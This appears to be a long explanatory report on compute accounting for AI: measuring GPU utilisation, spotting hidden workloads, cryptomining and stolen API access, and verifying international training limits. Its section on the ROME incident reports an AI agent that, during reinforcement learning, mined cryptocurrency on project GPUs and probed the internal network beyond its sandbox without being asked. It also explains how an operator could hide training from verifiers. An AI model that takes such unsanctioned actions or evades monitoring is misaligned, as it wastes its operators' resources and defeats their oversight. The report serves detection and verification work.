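GPUs spend time exchanging parameters and results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this overhead at roughly 10–15% for one common method on 64 GPUs. When engineers divide a model's layers among groups of GPUs, the later groups also wait for the earlier ones at the start of each batch, and the earlier ones wait at the end. The guide puts that loss at 15–25% with four groups. Better software can overlap some of the communication with arithmetic. For example, Wongpanich and colleagues cite a 500-billion-parameter language model that reached 72% of peak on 1,024 TPUs.

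Memory waits occur when the arithmetic units finish before the next data arrive. This happened in Enskat and Wiesner's tests that processed one text at a time, where utilisation and power stayed fairly high but MFU fell sharply. In a large run, a single slow GPU can have a similar effect on thousands of others, because they must all wait for its results.

Recomputation is different because the chips are doing real arithmetic. Training software normally stores intermediate results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, it can discard them and calculate them again. Repeating the whole forward pass adds about two operations per parameter for each token, raising the total from six to eight. MFU excludes this repeated work, while hardware FLOP utilisation includes it. A run at 40% MFU with full recomputation would therefore have a hardware FLOP utilisation of about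 53%.

An investigator who compared calibrated tensor readings with the declared training total would find a third more arithmetic than expected, which could look like a second, smaller training run on the same chips. The size of the excess depends on how much the training software recomputes. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) describes a method that repeats only selected steps, and its trillion-parameter model reached 56.3% MFU and 57.0% hardware utilisation. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,000 tokens without activation recomputation.

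Restarts account for the 8,000 unproductive GPU-hours. If the job used 1,000 GPUs, that is eight hours of stoppages and lost work in a 100-hour run. At Meta's crash rate, a run of that size would have about two crashes, and each would have to account for four of those hours. The training log should therefore show either slow recoveries or many more than two crashes.

### Discrepancies worth investigating

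High power use with little recorded progress is worth investigating if the tensor units were also active. Suppose the log for the 1,000-GPU job shows a crash at 02:00 and no training until 06:00, but tensor activity stayed near its usual level throughout. The GPUs did up to 4,000 GPU-hours of arithmetic that is not recorded in the training log. Hardware tests or an evaluation of the last checkpoint could account for it. If there is no record of either, someone may have used the GPUs for another workload.

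A job that does more arithmetic than its model requires is also worth checking. The first explanation to consider is recomputation, which the investigator can look for in the training configuration. Rerunning a short section of the job with the same settings would show how much arithmetic to expect, and would be stronger evidence than an engineer's recollection of which settings were on.

A change during a run can be more informative than the average. Suppose tokens per second fall by 15% while the model, settings and number of GPUs stay the same. If tensor activity falls by a similar amount, the chips are probably waiting more often, perhaps for a slow GPU or a congested network. If tensor activity does not change, the chips are doing as much arithmetic for fewer recorded tokens. Longer sequences could explain that, but the switch should appear in the configuration.

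All these comparisons depend on a reliable record of training progress. On rented machines the customer usually keeps that record, so a cloud provider with only the hardware readings cannot calculate MFU. If a developer reported false token counts, the calculated MFU would be wrong even if the hardware readings were accurate.

Low MFU alone is not evidence of hidden work. EngGPT2's declared training ran at about 8% MFU in one stage, and badly matched settings can push MFU below 1%. Hidden work can also leave MFU close to normal. If an undeclared program took 2% of the opening job's productive time, the job's average MFU would fall from 40% to 39.2%, a change no larger than the one Meta saw between cooler and hotter parts of the day.

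## Computing stolen by outsiders and by an AI agent

Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by running huge numbers of trial calculations that help maintain a digital currency's ledger. Research clusters attract miners because someone else pays for the hardware and electricity. *SIREN* (2025), a paper on identifying software on supercomputers, cites a 2018 report about Russian nuclear engineers who mined on their laboratory's supercomputer. *Using Malware Detection Techniques for HPC Application Classification* (2024) cites cases at Harvard and on European supercomputers. Some of these miners had legitimate logins, which is why universities have rules against mining. Mining on Clemson University's Palmetto cluster breaks campus policy and state ethics rules, according to EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer*.

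In late 2025, the developers of an AI agent called ROME reported that it had started mining cryptocurrency on their GPUs without being asked.

### The ROME incident

ROME is an open-source agent, a language model that carries out tasks by running code and using software tools. Its developers describe its training in *Let It Flow* (2025). During reinforcement learning, each attempt at a task, called an episode, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted network access.

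Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The developers first suspected an intruder or a badly configured network. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs, so the developers compared the times of the firewall alerts with system telemetry and the records of training episodes. The suspicious traffic coincided with particular episodes in which ROME, the model being trained, was using tools and running code. The model's logs showed that ROME had initiated those steps itself, though the prompts had not asked for them and the tasks did not require them.

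ROME's developers say it used GPUs provisioned for the project to mine cryptocurrency, "quietly diverting compute away from training". They regard the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, but their account of the incident includes no comparison with the model before that stage.

They then searched the logs of the whole dataset for similar behaviour and sorted what they found into problems of safety and security, controllability, and trustworthiness. To later train ROME to avoid such behaviour, they built ordinary tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing task that could lead the agent to change protected system files, and paired them with example solutions that avoided the hazard.

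The account reports that the mining raised operating costs, but it does not give the size of the increase, the GPU-hours used, the duration of the mining or the number of episodes that involved it. It also does not name the cryptocurrency or indicate whether ROME earned any. The matching timestamps are good evidence that the agent caused the network traffic, but outsiders have only the developers' statement that they observed it as evidence of the GPU use.

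### What the accounts would have shown

The developers published no GPU accounts, so we can only infer how the mining would have appeared in them. Suppose the reinforcement learning job held 64 GPUs for a day, or 1,536 GPU-hours, and ROME mined on eight of them for six hours. The mining would have used 48 GPU-hours, about 3% of the total. The job record would still have attributed all 1,536 GPU-hours, including the 48 spent on mining, to an approved project with a real owner.

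A drop in training speed would have been poor evidence of mining in this case. *Let It Flow* cites earlier work in which generating attempts took roughly 70% of the total time and resources. Most attempts finish quickly, but a few continue up to the length limit, leaving many GPUs nearly idle in the meantime. Mining during those periods might not have slowed training at all. At busier times, it would have reduced the number of attempts completed per hour, but harder tasks can also do that.

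GPU activity during the lulls would have been more informative. If only a handful of attempts were still running, most of the GPUs that generate them should have been idle, and hours of steady activity would have needed an explanation. But ROME's training software can move GPUs between generating attempts and updating the model, so an investigator would have needed its log of which GPUs were doing which task.

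The hardware counters might also have helped. Most mining programs do not use the tensor units, so high power with little tensor activity would have been a reason to look closer, though not proof, because text generation can also spend much of its time waiting for memory. These readings are practical to collect on shared machines. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) describes a tool that records tensor activity, memory use and traffic between GPUs on an 89-node university cluster.

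Listing the programs running on each GPU would probably have been the most direct check. The training software starts a known set of programs, which would not have included a miner. The system that ran ROME's sandboxes can also report each sandbox's resource use. If those reports covered GPUs, a sandbox that used a GPU for hours during a coding exercise would have stood out.

One recent experiment shows why an investigator should compare several readings. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 20 hardware metrics while a GPU ran different workloads. Training showed 99.7% utilisation. A program standing in for a miner drew a steady 87.2 watts, about a quarter of the power used in training and twice the idle power, while reported utilisation stayed at 0%. An alarm based on utilisation alone would have missed it. However, a real miner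 has to run programs on the GPU, which should register as utilisation. Either the counter failed or the stand-in did not work like a real miner, so the 0% figure may not apply to real theft.

An operator could also compare a job's measured power with the power predicted from its script. *Classification of HPC Job Power Consumption Using a Rich Feature Set* (2025) used job scripts to sort 1.5 million jobs into power classes, with 89% overall accuracy. This comparison might expose a job described as light data processing that drew as much power as a training run. It would be much less likely to expose 48 GPU-hours of mining inside a job already expected to draw a lot of power.

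### How well mining detectors work

Network traffic revealed ROME's mining, and it is a natural place to look because miners usually exchange messages with a pool, a service that divides the work and shares out the coins. *CryptoCatch* (2026) classifies connections by their pattern over time, then contacts the suspected server to check whether it responds like a mining pool. The paper reports an F1 score of 0.99, a measure that combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of mining that the detector found. It also reports that the second check brought false positives below 5%, compared with an industry average of around 30%, though the networks behind that average may have carried quite different traffic. The method also depends on contact with a pool, which someone training an unapproved model on data already in the cluster would have no reason to make.

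Detection inside research clusters is less developed. RWTH Aachen's *Misuse*, a working note on the German university's cluster monitoring, proposes counting processor instructions that are common in cryptocurrency mining but rare in other research computing, and flagging any job whose count passes a threshold. Legitimate software may use the same instructions, so the note suggests keeping a list of approved users and programs or combining the counts with other metrics. It gives no error rates and leaves open how to collect the counts.

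In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection*, Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) measured error rates, but not on cluster data. They knew of no public dataset of cryptocurrency mining in the cloud, so they tested six standard machine-learning models on two substitute datasets, one of traffic between internet-connected devices and one of network intrusions.

On the device data, five of the six models reached about 96% accuracy, catching 96.6% of attacks and wrongly flagging 3.8% of normal events. Because the test set had 104,381 normal events and only 3,005 attacks, the best of the five raised about 3,900 false alarms while catching about 2,900 attacks, so 57% of its alerts were wrong. The sixth model raised almost no false alarms but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

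Mining is probably far rarer than that on a well-run cluster. If one job in 10,000 were a miner, a detector with the same error rates would wrongly flag about 380 jobs for each miner that ran. Staff could not thoroughly investigate that many jobs every day, but they could use the alerts to choose which jobs to check against other evidence.

Chakravorty and Elsayed also explain why some earlier results on the device data look nearly perfect. With all the original data fields available, one model reached 99.996% accuracy, largely because the attacks had been recorded in consecutive blocks and could be identified by their timestamps. When they kept only five behavioural fields, its F1 score for attacks fell from 0.999 to 0.59. On the intrusion data, accuracy was above 99.5% when training and test data came from the same random split, but 77–80% when the test included types of attack absent from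 training.

### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves can also profit from AI computing without mining or taking over a GPU. Many companies pay to use language models through an API, which lets their software send requests to a provider's model. Anyone with a company's API key, which works like a password, can send requests at that company's expense. Google calls this LLMJacking. Its Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, its incident-response business, published a report on the practice on 2 November 2026, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

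Bills for stolen AI access can grow quickly. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* reports Google's finding that fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before they cut off access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* describes a thief who made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. That is about 17 calls a second, at roughly $2 each if the whole bill came from those calls. Shivam (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found a faster burst of nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

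The thief in the eight-hour case was supplying a service that resold access to AI models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. Google expects criminals to prefer this business to cryptocurrency mining because it pays faster.

The provider's compute accounts would probably balance in such a case, because its GPUs did work for a paying customer's account and it treats the calls as ordinary usage. Only the customer can tell that nobody in the company made the calls, and the customer may not see the provider's GPU-hours at all. The customer's equivalent of an unattributed GPU-hour is a charge that no team recognises.

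Some intruders use a victim's machines as well as its model access. @IT's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* describes an intruder who broke into a company's cloud account, requested a larger quota of Nvidia GPUs, and ran several large machines at the company's expense. Matching the cloud bill against the company's own projects could have revealed this use, and requiring a manager to approve quota increases might have stopped the intruder earlier.

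### When spending alerts work

A budget alert usually sends a message and leaves the service running, so it helps only if the spending data arrive quickly and someone acts on the message. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000 bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer whose bill passed both that budget and a $1,400 spending cap. Another account, which normally spent around $180 a month, ran up $82,314. A user in Japan reported a $44,000 bill that grew to $128,000 even after they paused the API.

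Spending caps can fail because providers design them to accommodate growing customers. Tech Newsday's *Google Cloud users report API key abuse leading to massive AI bills* explains that Google could automatically move an account to a higher spending tier once the account had spent more than $1,000 and been active for over 30 days. The higher tiers had limits of $20,000 to $100,000. Some users reported waiting up to 36 hours for detailed usage data. A thief spending $100,000 a day could run up $150,000 in charges in that time.

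A limit on requests takes effect sooner because it does not depend on billing data. A quota of 60 calls a minute would have limited the eight-hour theft to 28,800 calls, less than 6% of the actual number. Google's researchers recommend such quotas for each model, along with budget limits and spending alerts. They also advise companies to treat the unauthorised activation of an AI service as a serious security incident. In several of Mandiant's cases, the victim's AI services were switched off until the intruder turned them on, so even the first call was suspicious.

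Smaller thefts can stay within a budget. A company might budget $30,000 a month for AI models and normally spend $24,000. A thief who spends $100,000 a day will exceed the budget in about seven hours, and if the billing data are 12 hours late, the stolen usage will have cost about $80,000 by the time the budget alert arrives. A thief who spends $150 a day will bring the monthly total to only $28,500, which won't trigger the alert. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that two billion tokens a day may show up as a spike, while an attacker with modest usage may go unnoticed.

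When a company has already bought or reserved its GPUs, even a large diversion may barely change its bill. Diverting 2% of a 1,000-GPU cluster for 30 days would take 14,400 GPU-hours. These would be worth around $48,000 at the University of Chicago's average valuation of about $3.30 per GPU-hour, but the company would pay for them whether or not its own staff used them. ROME's mining was closer to this case than to the theft of an API key, because the GPUs were already assigned to the project.

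To find a slow diversion, the operator has to compare completed work with GPU-hours used, preferably for each project separately and over several months. A sudden fall in completed work per GPU-hour may be visible even if spending is flat. A diversion that began before the comparison period is harder to find, because it is already part of the baseline. The thief may also keep access for a long time. eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* reports that Google suspects a China-linked espionage group of running a downloadable AI model on its victims' own cloud machines. Earlier investigations had found that the same group stayed inside some research networks for more than a year.

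## The argument from unverified chip-hours

An outside verifier cannot rely on job records kept by the company it is checking. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an argument that avoids this problem without finding the hidden work. The verifier confirms what the chips were doing for most of their time, then asks whether the remaining hours would be enough for a prohibited training run:

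installed chip-hours − chip-hours verified as something else < chip-hours that a prohibited run needs

If this holds, no prohibited run took place on those machines, and the verifier doesn't need to know what happened in the remaining hours. A chip-hour is like a GPU-hour, but for any kind of accelerator.

This count is stricter than the accounting identity because a job record counts only after someone has checked it. In the earlier example of a 1,000-GPU cluster, job records accounted for 20,400 of the day's 24,000 GPU-hours, and only 500 were unexplained. Suppose the verifier could confirm 18,000 of the recorded hours and had only the operator's statements about the idle time and repairs. That would leave 6,000 hours unverified, twelve times the number that were unexplained.

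### From training transcripts to compute accounting

Scher and Thiergart trace the checking of declared work to several earlier papers. Jia and colleagues (2021) studied how to test a claimed training run by repeating parts of it. Shavit (2023) proposed rules based on this idea. Owners would register their chips, and operators would keep a transcript of each training run detailed enough for a verifier to repeat any part.

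Transcripts can confirm the runs that an operator admits to. To show that there were no others, the verifier also has to add up the hours. Here Scher and Thiergart drew on work that Mauricio Baker of RAND, an American research organisation, and his colleagues had not yet published. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into four tasks:

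| What the verifier has to establish | Example |
|---|---|
| Declared work happened as declared | A model came from the data, code and amount of compute that its developer listed |
| Declared work follows the rules | The model passed a required safety test |
| Declared clusters did no other large work | A data centre left no large user out of its declaration |
| No large cluster is missing from the declarations | A state listed every large AI cluster on its territory |

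Baker and colleagues use "compute accounting" to mean establishing that declared clusters did no large work beyond what was declared. It cannot succeed alone, because an operator can fill any gap with invented jobs if the verifier hasn't checked that declared work really happened, and the total omits the hours of any undeclared cluster. Compute accounting also helps the other checks. Fabricating a convincing record of a training run takes computation, and an operator with few unexplained chip-hours has little to spare for it.

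The four tasks cover only large-scale work, which Baker and colleagues define as what thousands of high-end chips can do over several months. Two thousand H100s running for three months at 40% MFU would do about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller projects could go undetected because they fall within the margin of error. Two small violations, one on a declared cluster and one on a hidden cluster, could add up to a large one. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit, for instance at half.

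### Re-running samples of declared work

A verifier can use affirmative or negative evidence to remove hours from the remainder. Affirmative evidence shows that the chips were doing a particular permitted job. Negative evidence shows that they could not have taken part in a large training run, whatever they were doing.

Re-running provides affirmative evidence. The operator saves checkpoints during training, together with the data, settings and random seed. The verifier later picks two neighbouring checkpoints at random, loads the earlier one in a data centre that both sides trust, repeats the training between them and compares the result with the later checkpoint. For inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests. Many simulations outside AI also save their state at intervals, so a verifier could check them in the same way.

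Sampling saves the verifier a great deal of computing. If 5% of the stretches in a transcript were false, and a re-run always exposed a false one, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% were false, 60 checks would have a 45% chance, and it would take about 300 to reach 95%. Some false transcripts would be wrong at only a few points, which sampling would probably miss. For these, Baker and colleagues recommend running tests that take little computing on every stretch.

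Even an honest run may give slightly different results when repeated, because GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding errors. Baker and colleagues think operators could make inference exactly repeatable with little overhead, for example by using whole-number arithmetic. For training, they cite experiments in which the random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating, though researchers have run few such tests.

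A matching result also isn't enough if someone could have produced the transcript without doing the work. Choi and colleagues (2023) proposed safeguards against this. The operator would start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order, and the verifier would test whether each checkpoint had memorised the data it had just processed. The random order is impossible in reinforcement learning when the model generates its own data during training. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that all these safeguards are heuristic and that someone may find a way to defeat them.

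The trusted data centre may be harder to arrange than the tests. The operator has to submit its code and model weights, which Scher and Thiergart think governments may one day guard as closely as the locations of nuclear weapons. The two sides would also have to agree on chips that neither suspected the other of tampering with. Simply admitting an inspector to the operator's own site would not help much. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

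One such tool is confidential computing, a hardware feature that lets an approved program work on encrypted data without exposing it to the people running the machine. It already works at limited scale on recent Nvidia chips, but the Oxford group thinks the most sensitive computations would need serious investment in data-centre security. Researchers are still comparing the options. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a meeting, co-hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed confidential computing, re-running, cryptographic proofs and physical sensors.

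### Converting verified work into chip-hours

A successful re-run shows that a declared result is genuine, but not how many chip-hours it took. Baker and colleagues offer this conversion:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × MFU)

The verifier has to assume a high MFU. If it assumed a low one, it would credit the operator with more chip-hours than the work needed, and the operator could use the surplus for something else.

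This caution works against honest operators. Meta budgeted 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3 405B, which takes about 26 million H100 hours at 41% MFU. A verifier who believed Meta could have reached 50% would credit it with only 21.3 million. The other 4.7 million hours would remain unverified even if Meta had hidden nothing, and at 50% MFU they would be enough for about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

To keep this error below 1% for a run at 40% MFU, the verifier's estimate could be no higher than 40.4%. Meta's training speed varied by more than that between cooler and hotter parts of the day, so this method alone probably cannot reduce the remainder for a large training run to 1%. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could give honest operators technical help to reach the assumed MFU, but they recognise that this would mean transferring technology, possibly to a rival state.

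Another option is to estimate how much arithmetic the hardware did and compare it with what the declared work required. Scher and Thiergart warn that an operator could misuse the allowance for recomputation. If the verifier allows eight operations for every six the model requires, an operator whose software recomputes nothing could use a quarter of the chips' arithmetic for another purpose. Allowing no recomputation would prevent this but make much legitimate training less efficient. Baker and colleagues' third option is to count only hours in which physical readings, such as the chip's electrical current, match a verified workload.

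### Proofs of inference

Cryptographic proofs let people check a model's output without repeating the computation. Anthropic has released FlashProve, a prototype that its Frontier Red Team built with outside collaborators. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, FlashProve produces a proof that a specific language model generated a specific reply. The operator publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic record that ties the operator to one set of weights. Anyone with the commitment can then check the proof that comes with a reply.

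The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. On one H100 and 24 processor cores, FlashProve handled about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was 18.78 MB, and checking it took about 17 seconds, or 21 seconds on a single processor thread. Preparing the commitment took about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests.

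To produce its proofs, FlashProve needed about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference software running the same model on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. An operator with 50,000 GPUs serving customers could not prove every reply, but it could prove one in every 1,000 with an extra 3,600 to 4,700 GPUs. The verifier would have to choose the sample after the operator had sent the replies, so that the operator could not know in advance which ones to compute properly.

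Even a perfect proof would show only which model produced a reply, not which chips did the work or how long they took, so the verifier would still have to estimate how many tokens a GPU can process in an hour. FlashProve also doesn't cover training. The software needs more checking too. Anthropic's team proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system.

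### Limits on connections between chips

Negative evidence removes the need to estimate how long declared work should have taken. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they constantly exchange large updates to its weights, but GPUs serving a language model can work in small groups that exchange little more than text with anything outside the group. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a cluster into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods.

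The limit is calculated from Llama 3 405B. In ordinary training, each pod would send about 810 GB of gradients, which are used to update the model's weights, every 6.2 seconds. That is 131 GB per second, and the pod would receive the same amount. A pod processing customers' input text would need about 85 KB per second, roughly 1.5 million times less.

Newer training methods narrow this difference. In one experiment that Scher and Thiergart cite, groups of chips trained a 150-million-parameter model with 500 steps between exchanges and did about as well as with ordinary training. Another method compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that a determined operator could make the exchanges 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which would reduce the required rate to 13.1 MB per second. They suggest a limit of 1 megabit (125 KB) per second,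 which is about a hundredth of what even that efficient training would need but still enough for text.

They also considered a run that divides a model's layers among 128 pods. With 100-fold compression, it could process 1,250 tokens a second, about 1/2,000 the rate of Meta's training run.

A pod could still train a model by itself. At 40% MFU, 128 H100s would do about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, less than a sixth of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The limit would therefore be good evidence against a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, but not against one of 10²⁴ FLOP, which a pod could finish in under eight months.

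The limits create practical problems. Loading Llama 3 405B into a pod over such a slow connection would take about 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart would allow a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At Llama 3's pace, a pod would take about 28,000 training steps between fast connections, compared with 500 in the small experiment. A joint run that exchanged updates only over the fast connections would probably perform badly, but inspectors would still have to monitor what was sent over them and check for hidden cables and radio links. The bandwidth limit might also rule out generating images and video, which need far more data than text.

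Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and expect that better training methods would require changes. A state that left the agreement could also easily remove the limits by replacing network equipment to restore fast connections.

### What 1% of a large cluster could train

A remainder of 1% sounds small, but on a cluster of 100,000 H100s it amounts to 1,000 GPUs running all year. At a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 40% MFU:

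100,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours = 876 million GPU-hours

1% of 876 million = 8.76 million GPU-hours

8.76 million × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second × 0.40 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure can stand in for whatever limit an agreement sets, although the EU does not prohibit training above it. Over 30 days, the same 1% would give only about 10²⁴ FLOP.

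| Unverified share of 100,000 H100s | FLOP in 30 days | FLOP in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 5% | 5.1 × 10²⁴ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ |

To rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP over a year, the verifier would have to account for more than 99.2% of the year's GPU-hours. To rule one out within a single month, it would have to account for only a little over 90% of that month's. But a run can continue from one month to the next, so monthly checks would not make the task easier. If the verifier accepted 1% of GPU-hours as unaccounted for each month and started again from zero the next, the accepted hours would be enough for 10²⁵ FLOP after about ten months. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total of unaccounted hours over as long as a prohibited run could last.

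Connection limits would make this much easier. Suppose 95,000 of the GPUs were in pods that could not take part in a joint run. The verifier would then need affirmative evidence only for the other 5,000, which supply 43.8 million GPU-hours a year. Since 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours, up to 16% of those 5,000 GPUs' time could go unverified. That allowance is close to the error in the Llama 3 example, whereas the verifier could not come close to meeting a limit of 0.8% of the whole cluster's time.

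These calculations all assume that the list of chips is complete. A thousand unlisted H100s would supply as much chip time as the 1% remainder, and checking the listed machines would not reveal them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting the chips in declared data centres within a year, but finding unlisted chips is a separate problem.

The verifier also needs an upper bound on how efficiently the operator could use the remainder, because the average efficiency of ordinary runs would underestimate what a skilled team could do. At 60% MFU, the top of the usual range for language models, 1% of the year's chip-hours would give 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the share needed for 10²⁵ FLOP would fall from 0.8% to about 0.53%. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak speed is twice as high, could halve that share if the software used it equally well.

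The threshold may not stay useful for long. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. If an agreement aimed to prevent a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP today, the share of the cluster's time needed to train it would fall from 0.8% to 0.27% after one year and 0.09% after two. States would have to keep lowering the threshold or accept that the agreement would only delay such a model.

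Fine-tuning needs far less computation because it starts from an already trained model. By the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The main training run of Apertus, an open model of the same size, took about 16,000 times as much. At 40% MFU, the fine-tuning would need about 300 GPU-hours, or 32 GPUs for just over nine hours. That is 0.012% of the 100,000-GPU cluster's daily capacity, and no published method of compute accounting is nearly that precise.

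### How useful scattered hours are

The calculation of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP treats all the unverified hours as coming from the same 1,000 well-connected GPUs. If the hours were scattered, they would be much harder to use for one large run.

Unverified time would also be 1% of the total if every GPU in the cluster had 14.4 unverified minutes a day. A hidden run could use those minutes only if thousands of GPUs were free at the same time, and it would have to load its last checkpoint every day. If loading and start-up took ten minutes, the year's useful work would fall to about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the unverified hours instead came from 125 separate eight-GPU machines, each could do about 10²³ FLOP in a year. That might be enough to train 125 small models, but the machines would have to work together to train a large one.

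This reply is strong when the gaps are accidental or when an intruder has to use whatever machines are free. It is weaker against the operator, who runs the scheduler and can choose where the gaps fall. A verifier should therefore not assume that a 1% remainder is scattered just because small errors usually are. It would be better to calculate the remainder separately for each group of connected chips, because an unverified 1% in every group is much less worrying than one group of 1,000 GPUs with no verified work.

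Reinforcement learning makes scattered time more useful, because separate groups of GPUs can generate attempts without exchanging gradients. Each group needs only a recent copy of the model and a way to send back its results. Reflection's reinforcement learning for its Beam model used up to about 7 million GPU-hours, which would fit within the 1% remainder. If generating attempts took 70% of the time, as in the earlier work that ROME's developers cite, separate groups could supply nearly 5 million of those hours. The remaining 2 million, for updating the model, would still need GPUs with fast connections.

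Connection limits would hinder this kind of training, but mainly for large models. Each group needs new copies of the weights as training proceeds, because attempts generated with an outdated copy are usually less useful. At 1 megabit per second, a new copy would take 75 days to arrive for a 405-billion-parameter model and about 36 hours for an eight-billion-parameter model. Scher and Thiergart also warn that future developers might spend most of their computing on generating synthetic data to train later models. Pods could do that within the limits, because they would only have to send out text.

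Small experiments need no connection between groups. If a research team tested each idea on eight GPUs for a day, 8.76 million GPU-hours would be enough for more than 45,000 tests. None of them would produce a model near the threshold, but the team could learn which methods work best and use them in a later run, perhaps on machines outside the agreement. The scattering of hours is therefore a real obstacle to training one large model from scratch, a partial obstacle to reinforcement learning, and hardly any obstacle to research.

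### How large a remainder to accept

Engineers can calculate how much training a given remainder would allow, but not how much risk a government should accept. An article in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defence and foreign policy, illustrates the difference with the negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Inspections would have settled some cases where seismologists could not tell an underground test from an earthquake, but they would also have created opportunities for spying. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, not technical results.

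A limit on unverified chip-hours would involve the same judgement. On the 100,000-GPU cluster, a remainder of 0.7% would be just small enough to rule out a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in a year at 40% MFU. One government might consider that enough, while another might insist on 0.1% in case the operator was more efficient than expected or had unlisted machines. Measurement could not settle their disagreement, because it would be about how bad it would be to miss a violation.

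Reducing the remainder also requires more disclosure. *War on the Rocks* points out that even summary reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could store the reports and learn more from them later with better AI. A state might therefore refuse checks that would reduce the remainder from 1% to 0.1%, even if it did not intend to cheat.

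The purpose of the agreement also affects how large an unverified remainder the parties would accept. The article considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could continue developing AI. If both sides mainly wanted to avoid surprises, they might accept a fairly large remainder. If either believed that a short lead could become permanent, it would fear small violations more, and the leading country might not want an agreement at all.

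The states would not have to treat every excess as a violation. Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to unclear evidence, beginning with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. An agreement could, for example, require an explanation when the remainder passed 0.2% and an inspection when it passed 0.5%, though the states would need to negotiate those thresholds as well.

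In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on how many inspections a nuclear test ban should allow. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests, which would have required inspections. AI negotiators could similarly limit large training runs but leave out fine-tuning and small experiments, since verifying limits on those would mean leaving almost no chip-hours unverified.

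## Classifying workloads from GPU telemetry

If a verifier could tell that a group of chips had spent a month answering customers' questions, it could remove those chip-hours from the unverified remainder without re-running any of the work. A company checking its own cluster also needs to know what its chips ran, because someone typed the "inference" label in a job record and it may not match what the job ran. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether basic readings from Nvidia GPUs are enough to tell training from other work.

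Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has a stake in the results. MIRI has proposed an international agreement restricting AI training, which developers could evade if they could disguise training as something else (MIRI, *Summary*, 2026). The two researchers published their workload code, so others can try to repeat the results.

### Nine readings a second

Nvidia's management library, NVML, lets programs query the state of a GPU. It also underlies nvidia-smi, the command most engineers use to check on a GPU, according to Nvidia's *NVML API Reference Guide*. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings from NVML once a second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, processor and memory clock speeds, and traffic in each direction over PCIe, the link between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

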